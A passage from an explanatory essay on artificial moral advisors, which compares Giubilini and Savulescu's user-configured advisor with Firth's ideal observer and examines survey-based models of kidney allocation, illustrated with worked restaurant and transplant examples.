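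The user's values also determine which facts are relevant in step 2. Giubilini and Savulescu can use this kind of criterion, though Firth could not, because they are trying to give advice, not to define "right" and "wrong". Different users' advisors will therefore gather different facts about the same choice. A strict utilitarian's advisor would estimate only the expected utility of each option, while another user's might also check the options against religious rules.

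### Two restaurants

Suppose Ruth and her brother each ask an advisor where to eat. Ruth cares mostly about how the animals lived, while her brother cares mostly about what the staff earn. The advisor scores two restaurants out of 10 on both points, multiplies each score by the weight the user gives that point, and adds the results. Giubilini and Savulescu give no formula, but this is the simplest way to rank options when some values matter more than others.

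| | Animal welfare | Staff pay | Total for Ruth (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Total for her brother (weights 0.2 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant 1 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Restaurant 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 8 |

Ruth's total for restaurant 1, for example, is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7. The advisor has the same facts for both siblings but sends them to different restaurants because their weights differ.

If Ruth could not state her weights, the advisor could infer them from her choices. Let w be the weight she gives to animal welfare, so that pay gets 1 − w. Restaurant 1 beats restaurant 2 if

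8w + 3(1 − w) > 4w + 9(1 − w),

which is true when w is above 0.6. If Ruth prefers restaurant 1, her weight must be in that range. The advisor could then offer her a place that scores 9 on animals and 1 on pay, or one that scores 7 on both. She should take the 9 and 1 only if w is above 0.75. A few more questions would pin w down quite closely, but none of them could reveal that she also cares about something the descriptions leave out.

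Suppose restaurant 1 has entrance steps that keep wheelchair users out, and restaurant 2 does not. Neither sibling mentioned access, so the advisor never looks for steps. If somebody had asked, Ruth might have given access a weight of v and divided the rest between animals and pay as before. With access scores of 0 and 10, restaurant 1 would get 7(1 − v) and restaurant 2 would get 5(1 − v) + 10v. Restaurant 2 scores higher when v is more than one sixth, so a fairly modest concern that Ruth didn't mention would be enough to reverse the advice.

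### How the advisor differs from Firth's observer

According to Giubilini and Savulescu, the advisor's recommendations all have the form "if *these* are your principles", then you ought to do x. This limitation comes from letting users supply the criterion. On Firth's absolutist analysis, at most one of two siblings who disagree about where they ought to eat can be right. But the advisor's advice to Ruth does not conflict with its advice to her brother. He can agree that anyone who weights animals four times as heavily as pay should choose restaurant 1, and still think that she has her priorities wrong.

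A true conditional also does not show that anyone ought to act on it. It is true that if you want to ruin your neighbour's sleep, you should practise the drums at midnight, but you still shouldn't do it.

Giubilini and Savulescu accept the loss of absolutism to respect users' autonomy. They cite Brandt's view that a relativist version of Firth's analysis would keep most of its other features. They do not believe in ethical relativism, and describe a relativist advisor as "a practical first step towards non-relativism".

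The advisor also differs from Firth's observer on each of the six characteristics.

| Characteristic | Firth's ideal observer | Artificial moral advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows every non-ethical fact | Has the facts it can find that bear on the user's values |
| Omnipercipient | Pictures all the facts vividly and together | Combines many facts in one calculation, without picturing them |
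| Disinterested | Has no interest in particular persons or things as such | The same, unless the user tells it to favour someone |
| Dispassionate | Has no emotions directed at particular persons or things as such | Has no emotions |
| Consistent | Reacts to the same act in the same way every time | Gives the same advice if the values, the selected facts and the request are the same |
| Otherwise normal | Has an ordinary human psychology | Is not human, but normal humans use it |

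Giubilini and Savulescu say that the advisor would be free of emotions "exactly like Firth's ideal observer". This misreads Firth, who did not exclude all emotion. Liu (2023), in *The Moral Psychology Behind Artificial Moral Advisors*, makes the same mistake when she describes his observer as incapable of any emotional experience. An observer who can feel for any lonely patient has a reaction that makes loneliness relevant. The advisor has no such reaction, so loneliness is relevant only if it is on the user's list.

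Giubilini and Savulescu recognize that emotions draw people's attention to morally relevant features. They think the advisor could do this better by pointing out the features that are relevant by the user's own standards. But an emotion can also alert people to something missing from their standards. Ruth might not discover that she cares about access until she gets angry at seeing a man in a wheelchair turned away.

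Consistency also depends on relevance. Liu cites Harrison's 1956 point that any two actions, however similar, differ in at least one respect. A program can therefore treat two cases alike only if it ignores some differences. Giubilini and Savulescu allow for this by requiring the same advice only where the advisor would select the same facts, so an advisor that never checks for steps still meets the requirement.

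As for normality, they suggest that the user and the advisor together form a system that is normal in every respect the user has not delegated. The difficulty is that Firth's observer reacts after he knows everything, whereas Ruth sets her weights before she has learned anything about the hens.

### Moral filters

Nothing so far prevents a user from entering cruel values. Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that the advisor would work equally well for a saint and a psychopath. They propose "moral filters", basic constraints chosen with the help of a pool of moral experts. The filters would limit which values users can enter and would, for example, stop the advisor from giving advice about killing or stealing. Giubilini and Savulescu grant that killing or stealing is sometimes right, as when someone steals food to save a starving person. But they think such cases are rare, and that users who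 know the advisor cannot help with them are no worse off than they would be without it.

A filter is itself a criterion of relevance, as the restaurant example shows. Experts who ban advice about killing must decide whether the ban covers animals, and either choice takes a side in a dispute among their users. If it covers animals, the advisor can recommend only restaurants that serve no meat, whatever Ruth's brother thinks about eating pork. If it covers only people, the experts have decided that a pig's death does not belong in the same category as a person's.

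Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, give the example of a filter against racial discrimination, which could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses. The owner's race is relevant to that user, but a strict filter would forbid the advisor to use it. A filter against all violence would rule out tackling an armed attacker. They conclude that whoever programs the filters has to favor some moral principles over others. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, agree that choosing where to draw the line means taking a stance on what is right and wrong.

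Giubilini and Savulescu answer that liberal societies already enforce tolerance and the protection of life, even on people who reject them, because people with different views have to live together, and that these societies didn't have to settle the foundations of ethics first. This is a good reason for having some filters, but it does not help much in choosing them, because societies have enforced terrible rules for the same purpose. In a slaveholding society, a filter against stealing would have stopped the advisor from helping a slave to escape, since the law treated the slave as property.

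### From a value to a measurement

To score animal welfare, an advisor needs a measurement, such as the hours hens spend outdoors or the number that are injured or die early. Suppose restaurant 1 buys its eggs from a farm where the hens roam a large field and foxes kill many of them, while restaurant 2's hens live safely in a barn and never go out. The restaurants might score 8 and 4 on time outdoors, as in the table, but 4 and 8 on injuries and deaths. With the second measurement, restaurant 2 would win for Ruth by 8.2 to 3.8, even though her weights and the hens are the same.

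Galatolo and colleagues formalize this step. Their advisor takes a description of a situation, q, and an abstract value, v, such as loyalty, and derives a precept, p, for that situation, written ψ(q, v) = p. It then checks whether the consequences of each option satisfy or contradict the precept. This check is deductive, but deriving the precept is abductive, because the advisor has to propose a way of acting that would count as loyal.

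For Ruth's Sunday, loyalty might mean "visit the friend who is counting on you" or "go to the match with your brother, as you do every year". The advisor would check how long Daniel waited if it used the first precept, or whether her brother had to go alone if it used the second.

Galatolo and colleagues tested 18 open language models on both kinds of reasoning. They used OpenAI models to write moral scenarios with sample reasoning, and people rated that reasoning. The tested models then assessed such reasoning and produced their own. The model with the best overall score, a version of Qwen 2.5, produced acceptable checks 97 per cent of the time but acceptable derivations of precepts only 70 per cent. All but one of the models were worse at producing derivations than checks.

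These percentages are rough, because another model graded the answers and its grades matched human ratings in only about three quarters of test cases. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may well do better. But even an excellent model has to choose a reading of "loyalty", and a well-argued derivation may not be the one Ruth would choose. A sensible advisor would show her the precept and the measurement it intends to use before it collects any data.

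An advisor may also leave out facts because they are hard to measure. Wages are easier to record than whether the manager humiliates the waiters, so a user who asks for fair treatment of staff may get advice only about wages.

### What users leave out

Galatolo and colleagues object that an advisor that only helps people follow principles they already accept risks becoming an echo chamber. Their own design would take its values from "the relevant moral authorities" of the population it serves. This would keep Ruth's oversights from deciding the matter, but the advisor would still be subject to the authorities' oversights.

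Giubilini and Savulescu expect their advisor to challenge users by giving them advice they dislike. Suppose a user enters utilitarian principles and the advisor tells her to give away most of her income. She may decide that she ought to give more than she does, settle on giving a third of her income instead of half, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. Each time, she adjusts her principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together, which philosophers call reaching reflective equilibrium.

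This works if the advice surprises the user. The utilitarian is surprised because the advisor has found an unwelcome consequence of a value she entered. Ruth wants a restaurant that treats animals well and gets one. The advice leaves out the steps, so she has no reason to reconsider.

Some of their other suggestions would help more. The advisor could offer considerations the user had not thought of, or show her what people she admires have chosen. It could also share information with the advisors of her partner and friends, so that a friend's vegetarianism counts when she books a table. If Ruth had a friend in a wheelchair, the steps would then go on her list. Strangers in wheelchairs would affect it only if the person who wrote the list of suggestions had thought of them.

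*Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) proposes a design that aims at this problem more directly. It leaves moral decisions to individuals, as Smith did, and uses a machine to give their imagined spectator a broader view. Such a machine must consider more than what is on the user's own list, so its designers have to decide how much more and of what kind.

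### Whether people have stable values to enter

Giubilini and Savulescu think that people who depart from their stated principles are usually making a mistake that the advisor can correct. Liu and colleagues think this misunderstands how people make moral judgments. On their account, people hold many competing values and reconstruct their priorities to suit the situation. Whether people find a harmful act permissible can depend on how it is described, such as whether the description emphasizes physical contact. Values also shift after events such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder, so a user may follow several pieces of outdated advice before she notices that her values have changed.

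Liu and colleagues consider this flexibility useful, because people have to respond to situations that no earlier list covered. This is plausible for Ruth's anger on behalf of the man in the wheelchair, but less so for a change of mind that depends only on wording.

The harm from the instability depends on its size. If Ruth's weight for animals varies between 0.7 and 0.9, restaurant 1 always wins, but if it varies between 0.5 and 0.7, the advice depends on the day she set up the program. The advisor could tell her that restaurant 1 is better as long as animals get a weight of more than 0.6, but it can't give her a threshold like this for a concern that has no score.

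People can also be wrong about which facts influence their judgments. Liu and colleagues cite research suggesting that blame depends more on causation, control and the size of the harm, and praise more on the motive, though many people assume that the two work in the same way. A user who told the advisor to apply one set of facts to both would probably find some of its verdicts odd.

The most worrying prediction from Liu and colleagues is that an advisor that learns from its user's reactions will recommend more of what the user already likes, which they call "self-reinforcing cheerleading". People tend to accept information that fits their politics and attack information that doesn't, and one set of studies found the same pattern in their willingness to act on an AI's judgments. Ruth's brother, for example, might reject every vegan restaurant until the advisor stops checking how the animals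 lived.

They also argue that users can only tell good moral advice from bad if they already know what good advice is, in which case they hardly need the advisor. This argument is too sweeping, because people can recognize the right answer to a crossword clue they couldn't solve. Similarly, Ruth may know exactly what she wants for the hens without knowing which farm provides it. The argument is stronger when the user needs help deciding what should matter to her.

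### Giving answers or asking questions

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, raise a different objection, which would apply even if users had good and stable values. They note that you can let someone know it is raining by telling her, in which case she relies on your word, or by pointing to the window. Similarly, an "authority machine" tells users what to do, and an "inspiration machine" gets them to work it out.

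They classify Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor as an authority machine. A user who has entered her own values may feel that her moral work is finished and follow the advice without understanding it. She would be unable to apply it to a new case, and if the program stopped working, she would be no better at moral decisions than before. She might even be worse, just as drivers who rely on navigation apps can lose their sense of direction.

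An experiment described in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) gives some support to the worry about deference. People received advice on a moral dilemma, with or without an argument, and it influenced their judgments either way. This was true whether the experimenters attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. According to the paper, the dilemma itself explains the result, because people who are torn may welcome any recommendation. Liu and colleagues' examples of motivated reasoning, by contrast, mostly involve people with firm opinions. The result is discouraging for designers who hope that adding reasons to the advice will make users think for themselves.

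Relying on a machine for ordinary facts is much less objectionable, since nobody becomes a worse person by failing to inspect a henhouse. An advisor could give Ruth the scores without the total and let her weigh them herself, although she would still depend on it to choose which scores to include.

Landes and colleagues favour the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020. It has no list of values from either the user or experts. It asks users why they believe something, what they mean by a word, and whether two of their statements contradict each other. It also provides empirical information, warns of biases and describes what others did in similar situations.

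This reduces the risk that users will simply obey, but the choice of question still affects which facts they consider. One question Landes and colleagues suggest for an inspiration machine is "why might you choose the vegan pizza over the steak?" It will make most people think of animals, and few will think of the cook's wages. Users who see the question as neutral may be less likely to notice its influence than that of an open recommendation.

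Landes and colleagues admit that inspiration machines would be hard to build. Users would have to take the machine's questions seriously enough to think about them, without treating it as an authority. People also generally expect an assistant to save them effort.

### Models trained on one person

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) criticize the 2017 advisor for relying on a fixed set of values, even though Giubilini and Savulescu, who proposed it, are among them. They also criticize the Socratic assistant because its emphasis on logical rigour may leave too little room for emotions. Their alternative, iSAGE, is a language model that developers would train further on material from a single user, such as diaries, social media posts, answers to ethical questionnaires and records of behaviour.

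iSAGE would infer the user's values from this material and track how they change. Asked for advice, it might reply that a person who has made her choices puts x and y above z and would therefore probably do a. It would also say how confident it was and which evidence it had used. In one of their examples, Alex values her family but has a demanding new job. iSAGE compares her calendar and email with her earlier habits, points out that her visits home are becoming rarer, and lets her decide whether she is happy with that.

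Alex's case shows the advantage of this design, which can find facts about the user's own conduct that she has not noticed. It is less suited to finding facts about other people. If Ruth has never written or done anything related to wheelchair access, nothing in her records will lead iSAGE to look for steps.

Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of values. Ruth may buy the cheapest eggs because she does not care about hens or because she is short of money. A prediction of what she would do is also not in itself a reason for her to do it. For example, a model trained on a slaveholder's letters could describe his priorities accurately and help him live by them.

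Giubilini and colleagues suggest that iSAGE could consult models based on other people, including philosophers such as Peter Singer. A model based on Singer would presumably bring in facts about the hens even if the user had never asked about them. But users would choose whom to consult. Liu and colleagues recall Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. He could ask a priest for advice, but he would already have a good idea of the answer when he chose which priest to ask.

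Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet applied such a model to personal moral guidance, and that it would need highly sensitive data. They also mention the objection that such a system may lead people to work on the parts of their character that it can measure and neglect the rest.

### A narrower advisor

Liu and colleagues think an advisor for doctors would be more realistic than one for every moral decision. Hospitals have detailed records and trained ethicists, and many doctors learn the same four principles: respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just. With a shared list, the advice depends less on what each user enters. The principles still conflict, for instance when a patient who may not be capable of deciding refuses a treatment that would clearly help.

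Giubilini and Savulescu cited IBM's Watson, which assisted with diagnosis and treatment, as an example of the technology they had in mind. According to Liu and colleagues, IBM shelved the project in 2020, and some of Watson's cancer treatment recommendations had been unsafe. They add that Watson recommended treatments based only on how long patients survive without disease. It therefore could not account for a patient who would accept a greater risk of relapse to avoid another year of chemotherapy.

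## Choosing the facts by survey in kidney allocation

Roughly 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, and there are not enough for all of them. If every surgeon consulted an advisor set up with his or her own values, a patient's chances would depend on who was on duty. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose drawing the list of relevant facts from many people instead. They also want to correct people's answers for common mistakes, and they name the ideal observer tradition, including Firth, as their inspiration.

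A transplant surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg about being woken at three in the morning, after a donor had died in a car crash, with a few minutes to decide which of his patients would receive the kidney. He was groggy, could not review their charts, and presumably liked some of the patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would like him to have a program that predicts what he would decide if he were informed, clear-headed and impartial. He would still make the decision, but if it differed from the program's prediction, he would have a reason to think again.

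### From a list of features to a model

The method has five steps before any correction:

1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Edit the answers by merging duplicates, clarifying vague ones and adding features that ethicists have proposed.
3. Show the edited list to new participants, who can accept, reject or add features.
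4. Describe pairs of patients in which the accepted features conflict, and ask who should get the kidney.
5. Use machine learning to find the model that best predicts each participant's choices.

Step 4 is necessary because people seem to be better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should count. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also let participants flip a coin between two patients, which shows what differences the participants consider too small to matter.

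In early surveys, nearly all participants wanted hospitals to ignore a patient's race, religion, gender, wealth, politics, sexual orientation and dependence on government assistance. Almost all accepted urgency, time on the waiting list, likelihood of success, age, health and life expectancy as factors. Participants were divided over mental health, criminal records and number of dependents.

People can agree that a feature should count without agreeing on which fact makes it relevant. Some may accept age as a criterion only because younger patients usually live longer with a new kidney. For them, age is evidence of a morally relevant fact, as Ruth's diary entry was evidence of her promise. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest varying life expectancy independently of age. If participants stop favouring the younger patient when both patients have 20 years to gain, age mattered to them only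 as evidence.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that any ideal observer theory must specify which features of acts matter, which Firth thought he could not do. They avoid the circularity he faced by treating an ideal observer's disapproval only as evidence that an act is wrong. That leaves open whether their list of features is right, and they grant that a survey alone cannot show which features should count.

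### Correcting the answers

In 1976 US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that most Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it unacceptable if they were better informed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to test such claims by experiment.

To correct for ignorance, they would give participants different amounts of information about the same patients and measure how their choices change. Suppose 70 per cent of participants prefer a patient with no other illness to one whose skin cancer is in remission, but only 55 per cent do after a doctor explains the prognosis. The corrected model should predict 55 per cent.

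To correct for confusion, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would vary the number of features people compare, for example from three to six to nine. If someone gives alcohol a lot of weight only when there are nine features, overload may be the cause. But one of the six extra features might also give her a good reason to care more about alcohol, and they admit that it may be hard to tell the difference.

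To reduce bias, the researchers would leave features such as race out of the patient descriptions. They would then check whether the model still treats Black and white patients differently.

These corrections bring the model closer to Firth's well-informed and disinterested observer. But Firth's observer knows every fact, while an experimenter has to choose what to tell people. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count a changed judgment as an improvement only if the new information is relevant and the participants see it as relevant. Suppose participants learn that one patient served a prison sentence for assault, and many of them switch to the other patient. The experimenter has either corrected their ignorance or introduced a prejudice, depending on whether a criminal record should count, and people disagree about that.

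The correction for bias needs a moral judgment too, because somebody has to decide which influences are biases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave this to the participants' consensus, so that they help people apply their own standards rather than impose others. This justifies the method well to the surgeon, who wants to live up to his standards, but less well to a patient who is denied a kidney because of standards he rejects. The list of biases also depends on who is surveyed, and slaveholders would have produced a very different one.

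### Eight imaginary patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues had already carried out a small version of the survey steps, without the corrections, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). They studied kidney exchanges. Suppose a woman needs a kidney and her husband would give her one of his, but their blood types are incompatible. If another couple has the opposite problem, each husband can give a kidney to the other's wife. Computers search for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and often several sets are equally large. Freedman and colleagues used moral preferences only to break such ties.

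They first asked 100 people recruited online to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as an attribute that ought to count and 10 times as one that ought not to. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 mentions in favour and 5 against, and general health had 44 in favour and 9 against. Dependents came fourth with 18 and 5, followed by criminal records with 9 and 4.

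All of these attributes had more mentions in favour than against, but Freedman and colleagues kept only the first three, because support dropped sharply after that. The survey had also offered age as an example, which probably increased its lead. Because the question was open, the answers reflected what came to mind, and Freedman and colleagues point out that 30 participants might have accepted criminal records as a factor if asked directly. So although the public proposed the attributes, the researchers chose the cut-off that excluded whether a patient has small children.

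Next, Freedman and colleagues gave each attribute two values and combined them into eight imaginary patients. A new group of 289 people each chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs, which produced 8,092 choices. The researchers used these choices to estimate a score for each patient.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other serious illness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 |
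| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their games. If two patients have scores p and q, the model predicts that a randomly chosen participant will prefer the first with probability

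p / (p + q).

If a 30-year-old who had five drinks a day is compared with a 70-year-old who had one a month, and neither has another illness, the probability of choosing the younger patient is 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 0.60. About four people in ten would therefore give the kidney to the older patient. But if the exchange has to choose between these two, the algorithm picks the younger one every time, because his score is higher.

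The scores also don't measure how much more important it is to save one patient than another. The first patient's score is more than four times the second's because participants chose him so consistently, but they could have done that even if they thought his claim only slightly stronger. Freedman and colleagues therefore tried a second set of weights with the same ranking but tiny, equal gaps, from 1 down to 0.993. The two sets can lead to different choices. Suppose the exchange can save either the patients ranked first and last or two patients who both have the second-ranked profile. The first option scores higher under the original weights, by 1.003 to 0.472, but the second scores higher under the new ones, by 1.998 to 1.993. In the simulations, however, the two sets of weights produced very similar matches, so the matches depended almost entirely on the ranking.

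Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. About 62 per cent of patient-donor pairs found a match with or without the weights. Every kind of patient had roughly that chance without the weights, but the weights made patients of the top-ranked kind nearly twice as likely to find a match as those of the bottom-ranked kind.

Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. A type O patient can receive a kidney only from a type O donor, so several patients may be competing for one kidney and ties are common. The participants had never considered blood type as a reason to treat drinkers differently, but a history of heavy drinking would lower a type O patient's chance of getting a kidney far more than it would for most other patients.

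Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Doctors, patients and donors would have to take part, and participants would need expert advice, for instance about the prognosis for skin cancer in remission.

### Answers that change from day to day

Freedman and colleagues questioned each participant once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, some of which were repeated in every session with the patients and features in a different order. In the larger of their two studies, 52 participants answered enough questions to be included.

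One recurring question offered a choice between these patients:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Participants chose A 52.9 per cent of the time. On average, each person made their more frequent choice 86.4 per cent of the time. Two other controversial questions gave similar results. For three questions with an obvious answer, people made their more frequent choice at least 99 per cent of the time on average. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any recurring question.

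People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each participant's choices how strong a claim that person thought each patient had. Answers tended to be less stable when the two patients' estimated claims were nearly equal.

This makes the instability look less troubling. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving has no reason to pick the same one every time, and a coin-flip option would let her say they are equal. But the choice matters to the patients, and it would be hard to justify a policy that denied one of them a transplant because of the day the survey took place. Close cases also reveal the most about how a person weighs the facts. If every participant answered only easy questions, a researcher would learn that 20 years of life matter more than none,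 but not how many years outweigh having a dependent.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. The comparison is uneven, so the small gap is only weak evidence that people hardly agree with themselves more than with strangers. The models of the same person used one session each, whereas the models of different people used all their sessions and so contained less random error. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted single-session models to a perfectly consistent artificial participant, those models agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time. Small samples could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person.

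### Reasons that do not fit fixed weights

Asking people many times would average out random changes in their answers, but it would not help if the model misrepresented how they think. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about their reasons for choosing between kidney patients. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight cannot express.

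Some participants cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A model with a fixed weight per dependent has to count the second dependent as much as the first. Other participants thought time on the waiting list became important only after about five years, because they had learned that people on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. (In dialysis, a machine filters the blood when the kidneys no longer can.) One participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other respects.

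The interviews also show that one attribute can stand for different facts. Some participants considered past drinking because it might predict whether the patient would look after the new kidney. Others thought that people who had damaged their own health had a weaker claim. These reasons lead to different verdicts on a patient who drank heavily and has been sober for ten years. A survey that records only "5 drinks a day before diagnosis" cannot distinguish the two reasons.

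Four participants changed their minds during the interview, some of them about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that working hours after the transplant should not matter, but while comparing two patients began to see them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. This is a more serious problem for the survey method than an unstable choice between two close cases, because it affects the list of relevant features. It also suggests that the order of the steps matters, since people may discover what they consider relevant only when they try to decide a case, after the researchers have fixed the list.

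*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more flexible model and applies it to the choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. The model first learns how each person transforms each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", and then combines the results. It also lets one feature change the effect of another. In the model fitted to one participant, extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents.

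The new model predicted choices only slightly better than a standard model with fixed weights. It got 90 per cent right in the larger data set, compared with 89 per cent for the standard model, and both got 90 per cent right in the smaller one. So fixed weights can predict people's choices well without describing their reasons. That would hardly matter for a film recommendation, but nobody can check a kidney allocation against the correct answer, so people have to judge the model by its reasons. A participant who was shown a fixed weight for each dependent might endorse or reject a view she never held.

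Both models also describe the opinions of a narrow group. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares how AI models and people allocate kidneys, lists as a limitation that its human data come mainly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) extends the approach to heart transplant policy. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) raises a difficulty that the kidney surveys could mostly ignore, because their participants had nothing to gain. When respondents will live with the policy, their answers may reflect their own objectives rather than their ethical priorities. For example, a hospital whose patients have waited unusually long has a reason to exaggerate the importance of waiting time.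 A survey of stakeholders deliberately includes such judges, whom Firth excluded by definition. The second paper recommends designing the questions and the method of combining answers so that respondents gain nothing by misreporting.

### Fixed attributes and forbidden ones

The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018, is the best-known survey of moral preferences for machines, but it skipped the first step. Visitors to a website made almost 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. The designers had chosen nine contrasts in advance, including young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, higher or lower social status, and crossing legally or illegally.

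Participants could express a preference on each contrast but could not say that the difference should not be considered. Someone who thought it outrageous to consider social status still had to choose between the executive and the homeless man. If she chose at random, her answers would look the same as those of someone who thought status was a proper consideration but valued the two lives equally. The results were therefore informative about people's preferences but poor evidence about which facts are morally relevant.

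A German government commission on automated driving had taken the opposite approach in 2017. It prohibited any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition, when an accident is unavoidable, but allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Many participants in the Moral Machine wanted to spare the young, but the commission did not decide which facts were relevant by counting preferences.

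Most participants in the kidney surveys accepted the use of age, which raises the question of whether kidney allocation differs from the car case. Younger patients and younger pedestrians both have more years of life at stake, so that alone doesn't distinguish the cases. A better reason is that a car can follow a rule that ignores personal features, such as braking in its lane, whereas a kidney has to go to a particular person. But a hospital could use a lottery or give the kidney to whoever has waited longest. Anyone who accepts age in one case and forbids it in the other therefore needs a further reason, which neither survey asked participants to give.

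### The US survival score

Kidney allocation in the United States already takes age into account. In 2014 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the national rules, introduced a score called Estimated Post-Transplant Survival, which was still part of its kidney policy in 2025. The score applies to adults waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor and is based on four attributes: age, years on dialysis, diabetes and earlier organ transplants. The network converts the score into a percentile, and candidates in the best 20 per cent have priority for the 20 per cent of kidneys expected to last longest.

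A lower score means longer expected survival. For a candidate over 25 who is on dialysis and does not have diabetes, the raw score is

0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 if there was an earlier transplant,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With diabetes, it is

1.262 + 0.032 × (age − 25) + 0.216 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.161 if there was an earlier transplant.

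(Candidates who are not yet on dialysis have a small adjustment, +0.130 without diabetes and −0.218 with it.)

A 55-year-old without diabetes who has been on dialysis for three years and has never had a transplant has a raw score of about 1.85. Age contributes 0.047 × 30 = 1.410, and dialysis contributes 0.315 × ln 4 = 0.437. If the same patient had diabetes, the score would be about 2.52, with 1.262 from diabetes, 0.960 from age and 0.299 from dialysis. Diabetes therefore raises this patient's score by as much as being about 14 years older would.

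The formula has features that Keswani and colleagues found missing from simple models of people's judgments. The weight of age depends on whether the candidate has diabetes, and each additional year of dialysis counts for less than the one before. But its weights come from records of how long patients survived rather than from opinions about who deserves a kidney. The moral decision was to use expected survival at all, and once that was made, statisticians could look for the attributes that predict survival.

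The wider allocation rules reflect a second moral decision, which is to give patients credit for waiting. Waiting time normally counts from the start of dialysis, if not earlier, so three years on dialysis count in a patient's favour as a matter of fairness, even though they also worsen his survival score as a sign of shorter survival. Agreement that an attribute is relevant therefore does not settle how it should count.

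### Taking race out

Race is not in the survival score, but until recently it affected when many patients could start accumulating waiting time. A candidate who is not on dialysis starts once kidney function falls to 20 or below on a standard scale. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from a blood test, and a widely used 2009 formula multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A white patient with an estimate of 18 would have qualified, while a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test would have had an estimate of 20.9 and would not have qualified.

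The multiplier improved the formula's average fit to the data used to develop it. But race was a proxy for biological differences that nobody had measured directly, and the multiplier treated all Black patients as if they shared them. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula without race. The transplant network prohibited race-based estimates in 2022, and from 2023 it required hospitals to find Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed and to correct their waiting times.

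To make those corrections, hospitals needed to know which candidates were Black. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg likewise argue that an artificial observer may have to leave race out when it ranks patients, but that someone still has to record race to find and correct unequal treatment.

### How an excluded attribute returns

Leaving out an attribute does not remove its influence if other attributes carry the same information. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the example of postal codes, which correlate with race and wealth. Suppose a city has two districts with 100 kidney patients each. In the South, 80 are Black and 20 are white, and in the North these numbers are reversed. A program learns from hospital records that patients from the North survive longer, perhaps because they can afford better care. It offers kidneys to 60 patients in the North and 40 in the South, and treats everyone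 within each district alike.

| | Black patients offered a kidney | White patients offered a kidney |
|---|---|---|
| South | 32 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| North | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| Whole city | 44 of 100 | 56 of 100 |

The program has no information about race, but white patients are more likely to get a kidney. Deleting the postal code may not help much, because the program could recover some of the same information from a patient's insurance, employer or nearest clinic.

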